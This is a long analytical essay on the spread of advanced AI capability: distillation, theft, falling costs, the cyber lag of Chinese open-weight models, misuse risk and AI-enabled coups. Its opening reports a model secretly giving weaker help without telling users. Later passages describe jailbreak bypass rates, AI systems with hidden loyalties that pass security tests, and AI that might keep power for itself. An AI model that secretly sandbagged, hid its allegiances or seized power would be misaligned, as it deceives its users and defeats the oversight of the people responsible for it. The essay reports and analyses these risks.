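Anthropic tried a related defence in 2026. When users asked Fable 5 for help with building highly capable AI, such as designing the software for a large training run, the model deliberately gave weaker help without telling them. This limit protected knowledge of how to build models more than the ordinary answers that distillers collect, and *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic has since modified it. A developer could also secretly weaken ordinary answers to spoil a distiller's data, but then honest customers wouldn't know which answers to trust.

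### Theft and independent rediscovery

A thief who copies a model's weights gains everything that a user of published weights does. If the thief keeps the file private, the developer may never find out. It is also hard to keep such a file within a group. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. A stolen method is less useful on its own. It spares the thief many failed experiments, but using it still requires chips, data and skilled staff.

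Independent rediscovery is the hardest route to block. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, secretly worked out how two people could exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. American academics discovered the same method within a few years and published it, but most people's computers were too slow to use it much until the 1990s. Secrecy delayed its spread by a few years, and the price of computing delayed it by more than a decade.

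Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, may be a partial case of rediscovery. The company said it had kept GLM-5.2's 700-billion-parameter base model, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Zhipu attributed all the improvement to artificial practice problems and more reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model's successful attempts. It is unclear from this account whether American models helped produce the practice problems.

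### Falling costs

Each of these routes becomes easier to use as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of r each year, then:

cost after t years = starting cost / rᵗ

If training costs fall threefold each year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $3.7 million after three years and about $400,000 after five. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods alone had been halving the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. If chips also deliver 40% more computing per dollar each year, costs would fall about fourfold annually, and the same model would cost $1.6 million after three years and about $100,000 after five.

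More recent figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cost of using models of similar hacking ability on tasks that both always solved. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. If prices kept falling at that rate, they would drop about 15-fold a year. The gap was larger between Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was released five months later and cost $0.28.

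These price differences overstate progress in efficiency because they are based on different companies' advertised prices, and the House committees say that leading Chinese developers operate at a heavy loss, supported by state investment funds and subsidised compute. But a buyer who wants the hacking ability that models had last winter still cares about the price, even if it is subsidised.

Lower costs also help the developers who are already ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an "access effect" of greater efficiency, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, from a "performance effect", which lets every developer achieve better performance on the same budget. The developers with the most compute can therefore discover new capabilities first, while older ones spread to other developers.

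A simple model shows how long their lead might last. Suppose that performance depends only on compute multiplied by efficiency, and that one developer has k times as much compute as another. The second then reaches any given level later by:

delay in years = log k / log r

If the compute needed to match a given AI model falls fourfold each year, a developer with 100 times as much compute as a rival is about 3.3 years ahead. Faster efficiency gains would shorten that lead without changing the difference in compute. Epoch AI's figures give the United States about seven times as much AI compute as China, which would put China about 17 months behind at the same fourfold rate. The measured gap is much smaller. Published research, skilled engineers and distillation could help explain this, as could American companies dividing their compute among several competing models and a very large number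 of customers.

### How far behind Chinese models are

To measure the lag, a tester gives a model a set of tasks, finds an earlier frontier model that performed about as well, and counts the months between their releases. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, a figure the policy analyst Mahmood (2026) cited in testimony to Congress. These estimates use release dates, so they miss any time a developer spent using a finished model privately.

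The lag also depends on the skill. In May, CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind overall. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gave separate results for general and cyber skills. AISI tested both models on short cyber tasks and on simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack by itself.

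| Open-weight model | Skill | Tester | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | General | CAISI | | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | AISI | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | General | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | CAISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | AISI | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

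The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured on cyber skills through most of 2025. But AISI tested these models before it could see whether any open-weight model would match the unusually large jump that two closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had made in April 2026.

Kimi K3 did not match the leading models at exploiting browser flaws. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome into exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The leading models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none.

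K3 also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real, well-defended company would be harder to attack.

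These results fit the accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable. Anthropic's public Fable model has safeguards against helping with attacks, so a model trained on its answers would learn little about building exploits. But a model that wasn't distilled from Fable and had little cyber training would fail in the same way.

Zhipu came much closer a month later. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to strengthen safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared it with Mythos Preview, which the company had announced five months earlier and limited to trusted organisations that defend computer systems. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete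 exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but did not work on Anthropic's safeguarded models.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3, but other testers also rated the model highly. CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model up to then. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though the leading models did better.

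Anthropic had meanwhile moved on to Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen report Zhipu's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 slightly beat Mythos 5 at finding and confirming security flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but scored lower on the exploit-building test that K3 took (54.4% against 78.0%). Given six hours to develop attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

### Why cyber skills can catch up faster

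A computer can check most hacking tasks automatically, for example by testing whether a program crashes, so a developer can give a model millions of practice problems without paying people to grade the results. General ability covers many subjects where good answers are harder to define, and it depends more on a large and expensive first stage of training.

Zhipu's models support this explanation. In the government assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the exploit test and K3 scored 32%. Zhipu reports a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, though the comparison is rough because that figure is the company's own. Zhipu says it made this improvement without a new base model, and GLM-5.3 has only a quarter as many parameters as K3, so what a developer trains for can matter more than the size of the model.

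K3's results show that cyber skills don't always catch up first. Long attacks are also harder to copy or practise than short exercises, because one bad decision early on can ruin everything that follows. When GLM-5.2 stalled in AISI's simulated network, AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. A single figure such as "six months behind" is therefore a poor guide to when a particular dangerous ability will become freely available.

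### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

Free models attract users, whose improvements then attract more users. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US government commission, Luong (2026) found more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. People who first use Qwen for free may also later pay for Alibaba's cloud services.

Webster adds that publication brings start-ups attention, which helps them find investors and staff. It also helps companies that lack the chips to serve millions of customers while training their next model, because customers can run the current one on their own hardware. If the chip shortage is an important reason for publishing, US limits on chip sales may have encouraged Chinese companies to release models whose spread those limits can't reverse.

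China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House committees. In a speech on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that countries should encourage open source and sharing. Some observers took this as a firm commitment to open weights, but Webster disagrees, because Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and because the phrase about open source dates from a 2017 plan, which predates today's language models. He concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control.

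### What might lead Beijing to restrict them

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead it to do so, because anyone who used an open model to organise opposition would still need to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor messages. He thinks attacks on Chinese computer systems are a more plausible reason. When he wrote in August, the best Chinese models that government testers had examined were much less capable at hacking than the leading American models. Zhipu has since published GLM-5.3, so either Beijing considers that level of risk acceptable or it hasn't yet worked out how to respond.

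There are already some signs that access is tightening. The House committees say that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. The licences may reflect companies' need for income, whereas restricting access would be a change in government policy.

The committees see free models as the first stage of a strategy to make other countries dependent on China. They compare the models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE. That equipment spread through American phone networks because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees warn that replacing AI models could take months of work and that tracing modified copies would be harder than finding a radio on a mast.

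The report has a political purpose. The two committees' Republican chairmen sponsored it, and the press release announcing it, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), has a headline saying that China is trying to get American companies "addicted". The chairmen had called Chinese models a threat to critical infrastructure when they opened the inquiry in April, according to the select committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* describes a related appeal by two senior House Republicans for the president to support low-cost American models.

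The report's evidence on who uses the models is fairly strong, because the companies supplied documents and answered questions. Smalley (2026) notes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the report also draws on classified briefings, which outsiders can't check. The report's claim that much of China's apparent progress comes from training on American models' answers is harder to test, because nobody outside the Chinese developers can say how well their models would have performed without this distillation.

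The comparison with Huawei is also imperfect, because a phone network needs spare parts and updates from the manufacturer, while Airbnb can keep running its copies of Qwen on American servers whatever Alibaba or Beijing decides. Beijing could still withhold later versions, which would matter to companies that need the newest model.

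## How wider access changes the risk of misuse

The more people who have a dangerous capability, the likelier it is that one of them will use it. Suppose that n people or groups could each cause a disaster, that each has the same chance p of doing so in a given year, and that they act independently. Then:

chance of at least one disaster in a year = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1%, the risk grows like this:

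| Number of actors | Chance of a disaster within a year | Time until a disaster is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 69 years |
| 100 | 10% | 7 years |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8 months |

Each of the thousand actors is no more dangerous than each of the ten. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation would survive if many people could end it. As a guess at how many people might one day have that ability, he counted those who had written at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years, and found about 180,000. For civilisation to have an even chance of lasting another century, each person's yearly chance of ending it would have to be below about one in 26 million. The weapon in this calculation is hypothetical, so the result is more a warning about how risk grows with the number of people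 than a forecast.

### What the formula leaves out

Sotos counts only actors who could both make a weapon and deliver it. For nuclear weapons, he puts the number at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though the designs are comparatively well known. A thousand new users of an AI model would therefore add far fewer than a thousand actors, because most would never try to cause a disaster and most of those who tried would fail. If only ten of them could succeed, the yearly chance of a disaster would be 1%.

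The value of p also changes. A company that sees a rival hacked can close the same gap in its own systems, which makes the next attack harder. But attackers learn from each other, so one success can lead to several more.

*Who Should We Fear More*, a mathematical study of biological risk, treats an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. It finds that the most likely culprit is a powerful actor, such as a government, even though weak actors are far more numerous. Suppose a state laboratory has a 90% chance of completing each step, an amateur has a 50% chance, and amateurs attempting an attack outnumber such laboratories 100 to 1. With ten steps, each laboratory succeeds 35% of the time and each amateur 0.1%, so laboratories cause more than three times as many disasters. With only three steps, the success rates are 73% and 12.5%, and amateurs cause about 17 times as many disasters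 as laboratories. An AI model that completes some of the steps for its user could therefore change which group is more dangerous.

Whether making attacks easier would lead to more of them depends on why they have been rare. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of technical limits, and that many people would want to cause a catastrophe if they could. If so, AI could raise the risk a great deal. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* argues that AI's help with planning also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so it does not yet give attackers much more reason to choose a pathogen. That argument is less reassuring about attacks in general than about pathogens.

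### The unilateralist's curse

People can also cause a disaster while trying to do good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several well-meaning actors who could each take the same step, such as publishing a discovery. Each one estimates the benefits and harms, and acts only if the benefits seem larger. Because one actor is enough to take the step, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. This is the "unilateralist's curse" of the title.

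In 1859, for example, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few could do little harm, released some, and their descendants devastated farmland.

The same formula applies, with p now the chance that an actor mistakes a harmful step for a beneficial one. In the philosophers' main example, the harm is as large as the typical error in the actors' estimates (one standard deviation), so a single actor makes this mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor makes it is about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten.

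Publishing a model's weights fits this description well, because the developer can't take them back and a single release gives everyone access. If five companies have equally dangerous models and four keep them closed, the fifth company's choice determines whether the capability spreads. The fit isn't perfect, because developers also profit from publishing and can learn from each other's safety tests. The argument also doesn't show that publishing any particular model would be harmful.

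The curse works in reverse when an action needs everyone's consent. The most pessimistic actor can then block it alone, as when one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors share their evidence, accept a majority vote, or require a larger expected benefit before acting alone. In one version of their model, an actor who knows that three others face the same choice should go ahead only if the estimated benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates.

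One objection is that people who act alone can do good, as some whistleblowers have. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends such independence more generally. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the unilateralist's curse was a useful correction. The objection is persuasive for leaks and unpopular ideas, where the possible harm is usually limited, but weaker for a release that could help someone start a pandemic, because many good outcomes elsewhere would not make up for one such mistake.

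### Software and biology

Wider access also helps defenders, and whether it helps them more than attackers depends on the field. In software, a model that finds a flaw helps both the criminal who wants to exploit it and the developer, who can fix it and send the repair to millions of machines within days. The maintainers of Linux, an operating system that many of the world's servers use, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in October, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

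But a software fix protects only the machines that receive it. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as advising that some old systems no longer get updates, so their owners have to replace them or bring them back into support.

Biological defence is much slower. Scientists have to develop and test a vaccine, and then manufacturers and health services have to get it to billions of people. In the statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei worried that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas defending against it would take years even in the best case. The first Covid vaccines reached the public in less than a year, but vaccinating most of the world took much longer. Masks, disease monitoring and checks on orders for synthetic DNA work against many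 pathogens, but governments have to put them in place before an outbreak.

### Using the delay to prepare

Frontier developers usually reach a dangerous capability some months before it becomes widely available. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an "adaptation buffer", because defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had similarly argued for preparing society as well as restricting models.

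Toner accepts that AI could enable catastrophic attacks, but she doesn't think anyone can keep a fixed level of capability scarce for long, because the cost of matching it falls so quickly. A government that tried would need to monitor more and more people, with less and less success. She does support short delays, which give defenders more time before a capability spreads, and tests that reveal a dangerous capability early, which let defenders start preparing sooner.

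The buffer for the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos Preview lasted about five months, from April 2026 until Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. Defenders used some of that time well. Anthropic worked with technology companies and security agencies through Project Glasswing before such models became common. New Zealand's NCSC reported in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in major operating systems and web browsers. In May, according to The Record, Britain's NCSC told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates to fix newly discovered flaws. Britain also began planning a national defence system that would use AI agents, according to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup*, but it was still only a blueprint in July.

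Five months is enough time for a software company to fix many flaws, but very little for a hospital to replace its old computers and far too little to develop and distribute a new vaccine. The buffer can also end without warning because, as Toner points out, someone might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes attackers who combined tools made for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and gained no ability that a typical attacker lacked. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The attacks were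 easy to detect, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. It judged that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

The best-documented attacks were in South Korea. Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*, reports that suspected AI-driven attacks in early October exposed names, contact details and national registration numbers. Regulators had found no evidence that the attackers obtained account or card numbers. Lee (2026), in *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks*, reports that Shinhan Bank lost data on about 25,000 people, far more than KB Kookmin Bank (119 customers) or Hana Bank (89).

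The security company CrowdStrike identified a possible culprit in the bank cyberattacks, who spoke Chinese and wanted money. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that this attacker used Chinese models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, including GLM-5.3, as well as the American model Grok 4.6 and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Police did not yet know whether the attacker was one person or an organised group. If it was one person, the number of actors matters less than the formula suggests, because AI also increases how many targets each actor can reach.

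The US House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee called the Korean breaches an early warning about Chinese open-weight models, but the breaches are also a warning about neglected security. Korean regulators had inspected 555 financial firms by 8 October and found deficiencies at 130 (23%). Common problems included missing updates and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. Regulators had repeatedly warned about security after earlier incidents, including a large breach at Lotte Card in 2025.

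Japan's figures are more dramatic but are weaker evidence about AI. Companies reported 830 breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day), compared with 303 in all of September (about 10 a day), according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). They reported 2,094 from April to mid-October, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. The breaches since April exposed the data of about 260 million people, a count roughly twice Japan's population because many people were victims more than once. The figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total is probably higher.

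Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports only that AI is thought to have played a part in many of the breaches. It adds that one attack on a cloud provider can affect several of its customers, so the number of reports may have risen faster than the number of attacks. Publicity may also have led companies to check their systems and discover older breaches. Still, bad security alone can hardly explain a fivefold increase within weeks, because companies' defences can't have worsened that much so quickly.

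The number of successful attacks depends roughly on how many attempts attackers make and what share of targets are vulnerable. AI seems to have increased the number of attempts, while poor security left many of them likely to succeed. If attackers made five times as many attempts but the share of vulnerable firms fell from 23% to below 5%, no more attacks would succeed than before.

That reasoning may not hold for long, because it assumes that attackers keep using familiar weaknesses. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had just solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AISI had built. The testers had not planted a flaw for the models to find. If open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up, as they did with earlier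 hacking skills this year, defenders have until sometime between April and July 2027 to prepare.

### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

A few months before these attacks, American technology companies argued publicly about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* traces the dispute to the Chinese model Kimi K3, which nearly matched American models at a fraction of the cost. The US government was considering action against Chinese developers and open models.

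On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They accepted that publishing weights carries risks, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many independent researchers can find and fix more problems than one company can. They also warned that relying on a few closed models would be dangerous if one failed or someone broke into it.

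Google and OpenAI signed a little later, but Anthropic didn't. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business. Amodei denied this in his statement. He acknowledged that banning American businesses from using open models would shield companies like his from competition, but said it wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted developers to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before releasing it. Smaller developers' less capable models would be exempt. He wrote that even China would have to take part for this to work.

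Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips needed to run open models, and several other signatories build or host such models. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Amodei also called for tighter limits on chip sales to China and a crackdown on distillation, which would both hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. These interests don't make either side's claims false, but they are a reason to check them.

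The evidence on cyberattacks since July supports Amodei's doubts about the near term. David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders at first, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. But the signatories are right that defenders need good models too. A programme like Project Glasswing reaches only the organisations its developer selects, which might never include a small bank or a hospital in a poor country.

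Testing before release would provide better evidence than either side had in July. A foreign open-weight model that fails the test is difficult to deal with, because a government can forbid its own companies to use the model but can't stop attackers elsewhere from downloading it.

### Open models for dissidents

People who oppose an authoritarian government have a different reason to want open weights. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, makes their case in Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026). A dissident who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude sends those plans to a company, which can read them. A government can request the records, and a spy or disloyal employee might steal them. Closed models also usually require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people. With a downloaded model, the plans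 stay on the dissident's computer, and no company or government can switch the model off remotely.

Gladstein has helped activists use AI assistants, and he describes software they have made with them, including online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet is down. These examples are good evidence that activists find AI useful, but weaker evidence that local models are useful to them, because Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone can't yet power the assistants activists need.

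A local model solves only part of the privacy problem. It doesn't protect messages that organisers send afterwards, and police who seize the computer may find the plans on it. Chinese open-weight models may also censor political answers unless someone retrains them. Even so, a dissident can choose among many models and alter any of them, which a customer of a closed service can't do.

The features that protect dissidents also protect criminals, but the two groups don't necessarily need equally capable models. Activists can organise a protest or build a website with a model that can't hack a bank, so restricting only models with dangerous skills could leave them with useful tools. It would be harder to restrict criminals without also restricting activists if the general abilities that make an assistant useful also made it good at hacking.

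## How wider access changes the concentration of power

A ruler who wants to cancel an election or crush a protest needs thousands of people to help. Soldiers and police have to obey, officials have to do the paperwork, and workers have to produce something the state can tax. Any of them can refuse. When senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

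This check is unreliable, since enough armed men obeyed in Iran in January 2026 to save the government. But it is stronger when a ruler needs more people. Suppose an unlawful order succeeds only if all n commanders who receive it obey, and each obeys with probability q, independently of the others. Then:

chance that the order succeeds = qⁿ

If each commander independently has a 90% chance of obeying, an order that needs 30 of them succeeds 4% of the time, and one that needs three succeeds 73% of the time. Real commanders watch one another, so they tend to obey or refuse together, and a ruler can dismiss a few who object. Even so, a ruler who needs fewer people faces fewer possible refusals. Amodei worries about having too few "fingers on the button", because a handful of people with fully autonomous drones might run an army without anyone else's cooperation.

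Taxpayers have similar leverage over their rulers. Amodei argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the population, and that this arrangement could fail if AI did most of the work. Oil states are a partial precedent, since governments funded by oil have less need to bargain with taxpayers. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that redistributing the wealth would solve this problem. People might live comfortably on what the state gave them and still have no way to press it for anything else.

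### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three routes:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of government or military commander replaces staff with AI systems that obey that leader personally. Officers may put the constitution above their commander, but a drone need not.
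- **Hidden loyalty.** Someone who runs an AI project builds systems that secretly serve them. The systems pass security tests, the army deploys them, and they later carry out a coup.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government have AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking, persuasion and strategy. They use it to gain power until they can take over.

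Wider access helps most against the risk from exclusive access, because a plot that relies on superior hacking is less likely to work if the defenders have equally good AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share their best systems with several independent parties. Wider access helps much less against open loyalty, since a president who already commands the army could use a model that everyone else has too. It could raise or lower the risk from hidden loyalty. More outsiders can examine a model if its weights are public, but a loyalty they miss would spread with every copy. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want auditors to look for hidden loyalties and governments to buy critical systems from several suppliers.

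Companies could follow the last two routes without holding public office. Amodei ranks AI companies fourth among the actors he fears, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and other non-democratic countries with large data centres. He says companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure but could use their products to manipulate millions of users. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he recalls that the East India Company came to act like a state. He offers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one kind of check. Anthropic designed that check itself, so it is weaker evidence of restraint than an outside regulator would be.

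### Chips, power and trust

An automated army would still depend on people to supply its data centres with electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and to repair its drones. Workers in such positions have brought down rulers before. In 1978, striking oil workers cut off much of the Shah of Iran's income a few months before he fled. A foreign supplier could also refuse to sell chips, nearly all of which come from one Taiwanese company.

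These dependencies make a coup harder but may not stop one. Installed chips keep working for years, and a ruler can watch or bribe a few thousand technicians more easily than a whole army. Better robots would reduce the number of technicians needed.

Trust may be a bigger obstacle, because a ruler who hands an army to AI has to believe that it won't malfunction, obey someone else or pursue aims of its own. One participant in an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a coup leader would have to trust AI systems to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control them at the same time, so the systems could keep the power for themselves. A cautious ruler might therefore keep people in charge of the weapons, and those people could still refuse orders. A reckless ruler might hand the weapons to AI anyway, which would leave everyone else worse off than under an ordinary coup.

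AI systems could also refuse orders. Amodei wants courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, to have authority over autonomous weapons, either through an off switch that judges control or through training that makes the weapons seek out legitimate authority. He would ban their use inside the United States. These safeguards would be strongest where the ruler could not change the software. A ruler who had the weights could try to retrain the model, just as users of open-weight models can remove safeguards.

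### How long such a dictatorship could last

Amodei expects AI-enabled repression to be extremely difficult to reform or overthrow. From 2001 to 2017, dictatorships had an average 3.7% risk of collapse each year. If that risk stayed constant, half of them would fall within about 18 years. By the highest estimate, digital repression reduces the yearly risk by about a third, which would extend the 18 years to 28. For a dictatorship to have an even chance of lasting a century, its yearly risk would have to fall below 0.7%.

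No government's use of AI so far has come close to securing a lasting dictatorship. The argument that AI could do this therefore depends on future systems that could replace soldiers and police, not just help them find people. Such systems could make coups and popular revolts much less likely, but they wouldn't necessarily prevent a war with a stronger country or a fight among a dictator's heirs over who controls the machines.

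### Diffusion between states and within them

The spread of powerful AI can prevent one state from dominating others. If a second country gets AI as good as the leader's, the leader can no longer count on outwitting that country in war or breaking into its computers. Within a state, though, the spread of AI can strengthen the ruler. Citizens may download the same model the security ministry uses, but they don't get the ministry's police or identity records. The ministry can also run far more copies, because it can build or seize large data centres.

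The number of copies each state can run also affects the balance of power between states. A country with seven times as much computing power, roughly America's advantage over China, can put seven times as many AI workers on a problem even if both countries use the same model. Publishing weights spreads access to a model much more evenly than it spreads the power that comes from running many copies.

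| Who has comparably powerful AI | Between states | Within states | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | The leader might dominate all others | Depends on the leader's own checks and what it allows elsewhere | Lowest number of actors |
| A few rivals | They can resist one another, but may race | Each government can repress its own people | More actors, mainly states and large firms |
| Nearly everyone | No monopoly, though states with the most chips keep an advantage | Rulers and opponents both have AI, but only rulers have police and national data | Highest number of actors |

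At the end of 2026, a few rivals have frontier models, while many more actors can use models that are several months old. Amodei fears that competition among a few powers could produce rival autocratic spheres like those in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. None could conquer the others, but each could repress its own people. A balance of power protects governments from each other, but it benefits citizens only if they can flee to a freer country or get help from one.

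### The case for keeping democracies ahead

The worst outcome Amodei describes is a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship. One country would have the equivalent of millions of brilliant researchers and strategists in its data centres, and no other country would have anything comparable. It could combine drone swarms with surveillance, personalised propaganda and strategic advice. Because each generation of AI can help build the next, the country's lead might keep growing.

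Nuclear weapons might still deter such a country. Amodei replies that AI might locate nuclear submarines, disable the satellites that detect a launch, or manipulate the people who operate the weapons. A takeover by propaganda and surveillance might also never reach a clear point at which threatening nuclear war would make sense. He isn't certain that deterrence would fail, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. Countries that were behind would have several years' warning only if AI improved slowly.

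Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) bases a strategy on this worry and contrasts two futures. In one, the United States and its allies tighten chip controls and stop Chinese companies from distilling their models, and by 2028 they lead by 12 to 24 months. They use that lead to fix security flaws and set rules for the technology. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese systems spread through much of the world. The Chinese government makes up for slightly weaker models by deploying them faster in its economy, army and security services.

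Anthropic also argues that a large lead would make AI safer. In a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It says Chinese developers are already less careful, citing a finding that only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a test by CAISI, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that it matters who leads, but they don't show that a larger lead makes the leader more careful.

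The strategy would also help Anthropic's business by promoting American AI abroad and holding back Chinese competitors. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that the company has a contract with the US defence department worth up to $200 million. It also says that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, accuses the company of exaggerating dangers to obtain rules that would hurt open models. Quartz reads Amodei's January essay partly as a "positioning statement" by a company in the race it warns about. Amodei imagines the industry's revenue reaching about $3 trillion a year.

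### Racing and the abuse of a lead

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, rejects the strategy for a different reason. In *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024), he argues that if the United States and China race to build AI as capable as people, "the only winners will be machines". If nobody can reliably control such a system, it matters little which country builds it. Mowshowitz supports chip controls but thinks treating China so openly as an adversary makes a good outcome less likely.

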